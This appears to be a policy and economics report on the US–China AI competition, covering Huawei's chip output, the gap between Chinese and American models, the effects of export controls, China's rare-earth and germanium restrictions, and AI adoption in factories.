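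Defects also make stacking dies difficult. If 70% of small dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. With dies of 800 square millimetres, about 1% of stacks will, before counting bonding faults. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with roughly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. This is a rough calculation about a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. But the gap is so large that Huawei would still trail Nvidia if the estimate were moderately wrong, unless Nvidia lost access to TSMC.

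### One data centre, and DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the shortage at a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove. From this they worked out the buildings' power, then used Huawei's sales records to judge which chips the buildings probably held.

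The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites reviewed, only two are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Chip supply, rather than land or electricity, limited the Horinger campus. Contractors began clearing the site in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026, however, this one campus had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

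Chinese developers have nevertheless found more uses for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving a finished model is easier than training one because the work splits into many small jobs and a failed chip does not halt the rest.

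Chinese firms are also starting to train models on Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. If the claim is true, Chinese firms can now both train and run large models on domestic chips, though probably at a higher cost.

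### Why the models are only months behind

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index of test scores, puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026.

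Other tests are less favorable. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. Even so, a ten-month gap seems small for a country whose leading chip designer has a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output.

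*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a follower that has the same algorithms as the leader but trains with 1/r of the compute would be ln(r)/ln(6) years behind. A 25-fold gap in compute would mean a lag of 22 months, and the sevenfold gap in total compute that Dan Wang cites would mean 13 months. Conversely, a three-month lag corresponds to only a 1.6-fold gap, and a nine-month lag to about a fourfold gap.

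One reason for the mismatch is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its best training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Horinger could in principle complete a training run of that size. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents have a combined speed of about 8 × 10^19 operations a second at the precision often used for training. If the chips did useful work 40% of the time, 10^26 operations would take about five weeks. At 20%, which may be more realistic with Huawei's software, they would take about ten weeks.

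American compute is also spread over many companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It therefore expected a fivefold national advantage to produce a lead of only three to six months, and thought China could shorten that lead by concentrating its chips in one project. Chinese companies also narrow the gap by renting Nvidia chips abroad, which the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia counts on Nvidia's side.

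Followers can save on research as well. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to test new ideas. A laboratory that reads about a successful idea does not have to test all the failed ones. Chinese developers have also made their own advances. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one major index in 2026, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, writes that Moonshot is competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

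Some of the help may come from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also see other causes for the narrowing gap. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, wants the government to disrupt the practice and tighten chip controls. Distillation would explain a short lag better than a Chinese lead, because it requires a stronger model to copy. Nobody outside the companies can say how much it shortened the lag.

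The three-month gap is also only between released models. American laboratories use stronger ones internally, so Chinese developers are further behind the real frontier than public scores imply.

Compute matters more once a model is finished. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China could match American models while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies still has an advantage. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of shortages, according to the Hudson Institute. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. The shortage does less to stop Chinese models from spreading in other countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving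 Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American cloud companies run them there on American chips.

### Did the restrictions work?

Critics argue that the restrictions gave China a chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software when they could buy from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the controls could change this by pushing more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. Users would find faults, Huawei would fix them, and the chips would become more attractive. In 2024 about five Nvidia chips legally entered China for every Ascend that Huawei reportedly made. In 2026 Huawei will probably make more than ten Ascends for every H200 that enters.

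Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before the restrictions. Its national AI plan of 2017 identified hardware as a weakness, and large subsidies followed. The restrictions may therefore have changed the behaviour of Chinese customers more than the aims of their government. Some of the claims that China has escaped the restrictions come from interested parties. Geopolitechs, for example, quotes a Huawei executive as saying that Chinese firms have largely overcome them. DeepSeek's founder, who had less reason to favour Huawei, reportedly blamed a lack of compute for the gap with American laboratories.

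Supporters of the restrictions point to how much compute China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress modelled sales of the B30A, a more advanced chip that Nvidia designed for China. In its model, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A sales. The institute separately estimated that Chinese laboratories with H200s could build training systems as capable as American ones for about 50% more money.

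These calculations assume that Chinese companies would buy the chips and that Beijing would let them. Events in 2026 make the second assumption doubtful, at least for the H200, although Beijing might treat a better chip differently.

Both camps can be right, because the restrictions left Chinese laboratories with fewer good chips but also made China more self-sufficient, as the laboratories came to rely more on Chinese chips. If the contest is over by 2030, the lost compute probably matters more. Over a longer period, Huawei's advantage from so many captive customers could outweigh that loss.

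Even under free trade, China would have had less compute than the United States because its companies had less money to spend. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. According to public reports cited by the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If they had been able to buy the same chips at the same prices, the American advantage in new compute would have been about fourfold. The advantage in total compute is now about sevenfold on Wang's figure, so by this rough estimate the restrictions less than doubled the American advantage. Their effect may have been larger, since a company that cannot buy good chips will also budget less for them.

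Europe and Japan provide a partial comparison. Their companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout these years, yet America's partners scored far below China on AI models in Rhodium Group's index. Access to chips was not enough to produce leading models, and China's engineers, large companies and home market seem to have made up for much of what it lost to the restrictions.

The effects of the restrictions may be hard for Washington to reverse. Chinese companies wanted the Nvidia H200s that Washington offered in 2026, but Beijing left most of them in a warehouse. As long as Beijing thinks a later administration could cut off supplies again, lifting the controls would not restore Nvidia's old position in China.

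## What Chinese restrictions on minerals did to foreign industry

In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rule, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. It later restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These controls reversed the roles in the American chip restrictions, because the world's largest manufacturer was now restricting supplies to customers that included the United States, the country with the most capable AI.

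### The controls and the truce

Most rounds of Chinese restrictions came soon after an American measure. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also banned sales of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

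The package of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. From December, it would also have covered goods made outside China if listed Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of their value, according to the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). A $500 motor made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained more than 50 cents' worth of those materials, even for a sale within Germany. Beijing also planned to review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

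The rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended the October package for a year. It then suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as China Daily's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025) reports. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months.

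| Chinese measure | Announced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all countries | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | April 2025 | In force |
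| Five more rare earths, refining equipment, foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Tighter controls on dual-use goods to Japan | January 2026 | In force |

The April licensing rules had more practical effect than the October package, which got most of the publicity. Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the rules, points out that China has never suspended the April requirements. Japan's trade-promotion agency also thought, based on enquiries from companies, that the April measure did the most harm. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to American military users also stayed in place.

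### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, and the United States and Australia both have large mines. But the elements are hard to separate because they occur together and are chemically very similar. Refiners dissolve the ore and mix the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, so they have to repeat the step many times. If each pass multiplied the ratio of two elements by 1.5, an even mixture would need 17 passes to reach 99.9% purity. Real plants need many more, because they must also recover nearly all of the metal and separate a whole series of elements. Many ores also contain radioactive thorium and uranium, which few countries are equipped to handle.

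Other plants then turn the refined oxides into metal, the metal into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) puts China's share of the world total in 2024 at 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of the strongest type of magnet. These figures cover the four elements that matter most for magnets: neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. Myanmar mines more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium but sends its ore to China for refining. A new mine elsewhere would not reduce dependence on China if it also sent its ore there to be refined.

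In 2005 China and Japan each made about half of these magnets, but Japan's share has since fallen to about 5%. Chinese producers benefited from cheap energy, state research grants and a huge number of nearby customers. Suppliers of furnaces, presses and other specialized machines developed around them. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for one process that makes magnets more resistant to heat, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). The chokepoint therefore extends beyond materials to machines and know-how, which the October package would also have restricted.

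### How the minerals reach motors and data centres

Neodymium and praseodymium, combined with iron and boron, give a magnet its strength. Inside a motor, heat and the opposing magnetic field from the surrounding coils can together demagnetise the magnet. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium makes it harder to demagnetise, and the best magnets of this kind work at up to 230°C. The April licences covered dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium, so China could restrict the magnets that carmakers and arms makers need most while still selling many ordinary ones.

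An electric car's main motor contains 2–4 kilograms of these magnets. Robots need them because strong magnets let a motor be small and light enough to fit in a joint but still move it precisely. In a lithography machine, magnetic motors move the wafer back and forth at high speed and position it to within a few billionths of a metre. Data centres use magnets in hard drives and cooling fans.

Germanium reaches data centres by another route, as an ingredient in optical fibre. Refiners turn it into germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that fibre makers use to add germanium to the core of a glass rod. The germanium makes light travel more slowly in the core than in the surrounding glass, so light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back instead of escaping. The manufacturer then heats the rod and draws it into many kilometres of thin fibre. Fibre optics is the largest use of germanium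 in the United States, according to the US Geological Survey's *Germanium* (2026).

### Exports, prices and idle factories

China exported about 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, only 2% less than in 2024, but exports fell sharply in April and May while companies waited for licences, then recovered over the following months. Carmakers keep small stocks of parts, so some soon ran out. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan for more than two weeks. Several European parts makers also shut production lines.

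Prices outside China rose too, and European buyers paid up to six times the Chinese price for some of the restricted elements. But factories stopped because carmakers could not get magnets without a licence and, in the short run, had almost no substitute for them. Carmakers would have been willing to pay the higher prices, which add little to the cost of a car. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1% to that cost, which implies that a $40,000 car contains about $20 worth of rare earths. At six times the price, the car would cost $100 more to make.

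The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October package would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk outside China, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The agency multiplied the number of cars, phones, aircraft and other products that contain the magnets by their prices. It assumed that Beijing would refuse the licences and that manufacturers would not find substitutes, so the estimate is closer to a measure of exposure than a forecast. Germany's experience without Russian gas suggests that firms would maintain much of their output, although magnets have fewer substitutes than gas. The IEA also thinks losses in services that depend on the products, such as cloud computing, could make the total several times larger.

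Germanium buyers faced shortages for longer. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* (2025) reports that the American and European price doubled to more than $2,000 a kilogram in the year after China announced licensing, and was about $4,000 by September 2025. Inside China, the price at the end of 2025 was only about 13,700 yuan, or a little under $2,000. Trade did not recover quickly after China suspended its ban on exports to the United States. Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026) records that China's exports of wrought germanium were 69% lower in December 2025 than a year earlier.

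### Arms makers suffered more than AI companies

Civilian buyers of magnets eventually got many of their licences, but arms makers got much less relief. The 2024 ban still applies to American military users, and Argus Media, which tracks commodity prices, notes that China has blacklisted Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even more heat than neodymium ones, so arms makers use them in aircraft and missiles. Germanium lenses let night-vision equipment and missile sensors detect heat. In July 2026 Beijing barred dual-use exports to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. It had listed seven other European organisations in April and ten American ones in June. SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) says many observers saw the July list as retaliation for European sanctions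 on Chinese companies over Russia.

The restrictions did little visible damage to AI. In the first quarter of 2025, while China's ban on germanium exports to the United States was in force, the glassmaker Corning's optical sales were 46% higher than a year earlier because data centres were buying so much cable. American companies widened their lead in data centre spending that year.

Fibre did become scarce in 2026. The market researcher TrendForce expected world supply to fall 180 million kilometres short of demand and the shortage to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *光纤现货报价倍数攀升* (2026). EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that typical waits for networking equipment grew from three months to more than a year. Both reports attribute the shortage mainly to AI demand, with some fibre going into drones that trail a cable,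 and neither lists mineral controls as a cause.

The price of germanium inside China supports this explanation. It rose 83% in the first half of 2026, to 25,000 yuan a kilogram, according to 每经网's *稀有“味精” 供需错配加剧* (2026). Export controls alone would normally lower the Chinese price by keeping more germanium at home, so Chinese fibre makers were evidently competing for it too.

AI companies also need few magnets. The IEA calculates that China's magnet exports in 2025 would have been enough for 6,700 AI data centres, at about 8.5 tonnes each. A hundred new data centres would need only about 1.5% of those exports, and their owners could outbid most other customers if suppliers were allowed to sell to them. Despite China's ban on germanium exports to the United States, Chinese germanium apparently still arrived there through other countries.

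The July 2026 list brought the restrictions closer to affecting AI by including InPACT, a French maker of indium phosphide wafers. Manufacturers use these wafers to make lasers that send data through fibre. *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) reports that AI demand had already made supplies tight. One French company's loss of Chinese materials is unlikely to delay many data centres, but a wider ban might.

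China suspended the October package before the rule on foreign-made goods took effect, so nobody knows what it would have done to chipmaking. Existing lithography machines would have kept working, but their makers would have needed magnets for new machines and spare parts. Data centres account for just over $350 billion, or about 5%, of the IEA's $6.5 trillion of exposed production. In the United States, servers account for about 15% of the exposed production. AI's small losses so far may therefore reflect which goods Beijing chose to restrict, and for how long, more than AI companies' ability to manage without them.

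### What Washington gave up

Washington made several concessions while China was restricting minerals. In late May 2025, as American companies waited for magnets, Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane. It lifted those restrictions after talks in London in June, where Beijing agreed to speed up licences. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

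After the October meeting, the United States halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. That suspension is the clearest case of China using mineral controls to win a concession on technology. Washington had introduced the rule ten days before China announced the October package, and both governments suspended their measures for the same one-year period.

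The link with the other concessions is weaker. American importers also wanted lower tariffs, and farmers wanted China to buy soybeans again, which it agreed to do. Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell the H20. Lutnick may have found it convenient to present the decision to allow those sales, which many in Congress disliked, as an exchange for magnets. Still, on the day China announced the October package, Baskaran (2025) judged in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that it would give Beijing more leverage at the coming summit, and the terms of the truce support that judgment.

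Events in November 2026 show the limits of that power. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised an extension of the truce on 9 November. The extension was part of a wider suspension of tariffs and trade countermeasures while they negotiated a lasting deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The same month, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures against American restrictions, but it extended the germanium suspension on 24 November, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

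China's control over minerals did not deter a new restriction on AI. Beijing may have been saving the threat for something more important, or it may have got enough from the summit a week earlier. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the short extensions "a reminder of who holds the switch," and they do keep up the pressure.

### How quickly other countries can replace Chinese supplies

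Rare earth mines have an average lead time of about eight years, according to the IEA, so one begun after the April 2025 controls would open around 2033. Mines are not the worst problem, though. The IEA compares capacity outside China and Myanmar with demand outside China. It expects that demand to grow by half by 2035, to about 60,000 tonnes of the four magnet elements.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of outside demand that outside capacity covers now | Share in 2035 if companies complete all announced projects |
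|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 45% | more than 80% |
| Refining | 91% | 20% | less than 67% |
| Magnets | 94% | 14% | about 30% |

MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, began making magnets in Texas in 2025 and plans a much larger plant. Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet factory in Estonia the same year, and the Australian company Lynas is expanding its refinery in Malaysia. If companies completed every announced magnet and alloy project, they would produce the equivalent of about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035, as much as China exported in 2025. But demand will have grown by then, and some of these plants will make only metal or alloy. Many firms also never finance the projects they announce.

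The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining. One large American technology company can spend more than that on data centres in a year. The obstacle is that investors expect to lose money if Chinese prices fall. Across critical minerals generally, refineries outside the leading country cost 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Governments are trying to attract investment with subsidies and guaranteed prices. However, Enlit, an energy trade publication, reported that investment in critical minerals as a whole fell by 9% in 2025, and took this as a sign that political uncertainty was deterring investors.

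A stockpile could help sooner. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. A single day of disruption in the IEA's worst case would put nearly $18 billion of production at risk. But most of the stockpile would have to come from China, and Beijing can refuse licences to buyers it suspects of hoarding.

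Recycling will take longer. The IEA expects it could reduce the need for mining by up to 35% by 2050, but 25 of those 35 percentage points would come from factory scrap. Nearly all of that scrap is in China, where the factories are. Outside China, old electric cars and wind turbines will provide more magnets to recycle, mostly after 2035.

Manufacturers can also redesign their products. After the April 2025 controls, many magnet makers began replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium. Beijing then added holmium to its October controls. A supplier that controls a whole family of materials can often restrict the substitutes too, so designs that need no rare earths offer better protection. Motors without rare earths exist, but they are usually larger or less efficient.

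### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a supplier that makes too many threats drives its customers to build alternatives. This can be tested against events after 2010, when China also restricted rare earths, using quotas and licences. Prices rose as much as tenfold. Japan, the main industrial customer, helped finance Lynas, and its government worked with manufacturers to reduce their use of rare earths. Japanese demand eventually fell by 30%. In the United States, Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine.

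Part of the prediction came true. Foreign companies reduced China's share of mining, the easiest stage to replace. China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, compared with 60% of the magnet elements in 2024. But it kept its hold on refining, its share of magnets rose to 94%, and its 2025 controls still stopped foreign factories. China had removed the 2010 restrictions after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. As prices fell, customers went back to cheap Chinese supplies, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015.

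Chinese restrictions affected even Japan, which had prepared more than any other country. After China tightened controls on Japan in January 2026, Japanese imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline carried by Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making Japan look dependent, and production may have fallen less than imports if companies had stocks. Japan is still looking for other sources and plans to test mining rare earth mud from the seabed in February 2027.

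The record since 2010 suggests that brief restrictions do little to end a chokepoint, because the incentive to build a refinery disappears when cheap supplies return. A permanent cut-off would be more likely to end it. Since late 2025, China has let exports flow under licence and suspended its harshest rules, which fits the theory that a dominant supplier can keep more of its power through restraint. The repeated short deadlines work against this by keeping customers aware of the danger. Buyers outside China were still paying extra for non-Chinese magnets after exports recovered, which suggests they did not think the danger had passed.

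The eight-year lead time is also a peacetime average. Engineers have made neodymium magnets since the 1980s, so the process is already known, as it was for synthetic rubber in the Second World War. A government willing to accept the cost could probably shorten the wait, though it would still have to find the specialised machines and train people to run them.

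## AI and robots in factories

Supporters of the manufacturing thesis expect China to gain more from AI than the United States because China has more factories that can use it. This fits Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. But China would gain more only if AI makes factories more productive, and its advantage would last longer if having more factories also led to better machines.

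### Counting robots

Companies in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times as many as companies in the United States. In 2025, companies in China installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total, and companies in the United States installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers installed 96,400 of China's 2025 total, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700.

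China's manufacturing value added is 1.6 times that of the United States. After adjusting for this difference, China installed nearly six times as many robots.

The United States, however, has more robots per factory worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted 307 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in the United States in 2024, which ranked eighth in the world, and 166 in China, which ranked 22nd. For 2023, the federation had ranked China third, with 470, ahead of Germany and Japan. China's figure fell because the federation switched to updated Chinese labour statistics, which evidently count far more factory workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies 37 million workers. With about 2 million robots in 2024, a density of 166 implies 120 million.

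Some influential assessments use the old figure. For example, the USCC chapter *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* calls Chinese manufacturing the third most automated in the world. The USCC is the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

But China is catching up. Its robot density rose by 17% in 2024, while North America's rose by 4%. At those rates, China would overtake the United States around 2030. Jeff Burnstein, who heads a robotics trade association, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly.

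The number of robots in factories is a poor measure of AI use. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program in an isolated cell, and SemiAnalysis explains in *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* that a small change in a part's position can disrupt their work. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to obtain subsidies. China's workforce is also shrinking, so some robots will only keep output from falling.

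China is also less self-sufficient in robots than its purchases suggest. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market fell from 57% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. In car factories, whose requirements for robots are among the most demanding, Chinese suppliers had only 31% of the market in 2024.

### Model factories

The World Economic Forum keeps a list of "lighthouse" sites that use advanced technology unusually well. A widely quoted count put 45 of 131 sites in China and three in the United States. The American figure looks too low, since Yeung (South China Morning Post, 2021) counted seven American and 20 Chinese sites when the list had only 69. China's lead has since grown. In January 2026 it had 101 of the 224 sites, according to China Daily's *Lighthouse factories hit 101, buoyed by AI, big data and automation prowess* (2026).

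The World Economic Forum's *New Global Lighthouse Sites Demonstrate How AI Is Rewiring Manufacturing* (2026) brought the total number of Lighthouse sites to 238 in June, with new awards for eight sites in China and two in the United States. The Chinese winners included a nuclear power station, a logistics park, and plants owned by foreign companies such as Schneider Electric. Companies have to apply for the award, so the total partly reflects how much they want it. An independent panel chooses the sites, but the programme's advisory board includes Siemens and Foxconn Industrial Internet, which sell factory technology.

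The gains at these sites can be large. A Chinese shipyard increased its throughput 2.6-fold after introducing more than 25 digital tools, and Schneider's plant in El Paso raised on-time deliveries from 61% to 97%. But nobody compared these sites with similar ones that didn't use the tools. Demand for the shipyard's vessels was growing anyway, and AI was only one of several changes.

Reports about "dark factories", which are automated enough to run with the lights off, also need careful reading. SemiAnalysis writes that Xiaomi's phone factory makes a phone every second with no human workers. USCC reports one every three seconds with "minimal human intervention". If the factory never stops, the difference is about 20 million phones a year.

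Model factories and dark factories are not typical. In 2016 a German think tank found that most Chinese factories had only rudimentary automation and almost no digital systems. Larger firms have changed a great deal since then, but China still has many small workshops that cannot afford engineers to install and maintain AI.

### The "AI+" plan

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

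The plan does not define the penetration rate. It might mean the share of people who own an AI phone, the share of companies that use an agent, or some combination. If the target is based on ownership, phones alone could meet much of it. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that shipments of AI phones, computers and other smart devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026.

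In January 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies issued a separate plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). It calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses by 2027. It also encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for compute and models, which could help small manufacturers. The numerical targets are easier to check, but officials could meet them without making any factory more productive.

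Chinese agencies have since published several measures of AI use, with very different results. The planning agency's figure comes from Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and the industry ministry's from Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). A state research centre's figures appear in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026). The American figure comes from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories, described in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

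| What the figure measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China: AI "penetration" in key industries | Late 2026 | More than 80% |
| China: AI use in key manufacturing tasks | First half of 2026 | 34.2% |
| China: larger manufacturers that use AI | First half of 2026 | More than 30% |
| China: larger manufacturers that use large AI models | First half of 2026 | 10.6% |
| United States: factories that use any AI | 2021 | 22.8% |

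The 80% figure probably counts any industry or company that uses AI at all. The 10.6% figure is more informative about recent AI, because many factories have used simpler kinds for years, such as cameras that detect faulty parts. AI use in key tasks rose by 5.5 percentage points from the year before, which is steady growth but far from a sudden transformation.

These figures don't show that Chinese manufacturers are ahead, because the Chinese survey results are five years newer than the American survey and leave out the smallest firms, where AI is probably rarest. American use was also light, since McElheran and colleagues found much lower adoption when they weighted it by how intensively factories used AI.

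### Does AI make factories more productive?

The best American evidence comes from a paper by the same researchers, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to follow manufacturers that adopted AI. Productivity fell at first, and an earlier version of the paper found that profits did too. Adopters had more half-finished goods waiting on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut jobs, all signs that they were reorganising production. Early adopters that got through this difficult period later grew faster on average.

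When a factory introduces AI, its output can fall before rising above the old level, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Suppose a factory that makes 100 machines a year introduces AI, makes only 90 a year for two years, and then makes 105 a year. By the end of the second year it has lost 20 machines, and it needs another four years to make them up. If it closes in the third year, it never makes up the loss.

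Because some firms closed, the study's later gains describe only the survivors, and the average return for all firms that tried AI would be lower. The data also end before ChatGPT and include a pandemic year, so they are weak evidence about today's models. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and causes particular friction at established firms. If that remains true, a country with many old factories could have more trouble adopting AI than one building new factories.

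*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) examines listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022, using patents to measure how far AI had already merged with the technology of each field. Companies with stronger AI skills gained more productivity in fields where AI was already well integrated, and gained little elsewhere. Listed companies are larger and richer than most Chinese manufacturers, so the result may not apply to small workshops.

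USCC cites another study in which manufacturers that adopted robots became about 10% more productive. That is a large gain, but most of the robots use little AI. Well-run firms are also more likely to buy robots, which can make the robots look more effective than they are.

None of this research compares Chinese and American factories directly, so it can't show which country gets more from the same technology. It does suggest that the gains depend on what else a factory changes. Gary Wang, who has experience selling industrial software, describes the difficulty in *Manufacturing's Missing Revolution*. A factory that wants to predict when its machines will fail may need six or seven suppliers, including one for sensors, one for the wireless network and one for security. The software also has to learn from records of past breakdowns, which many factories keep only on paper or don't keep at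 all. Sales often take one or two years, and many projects never get past a trial in one plant.

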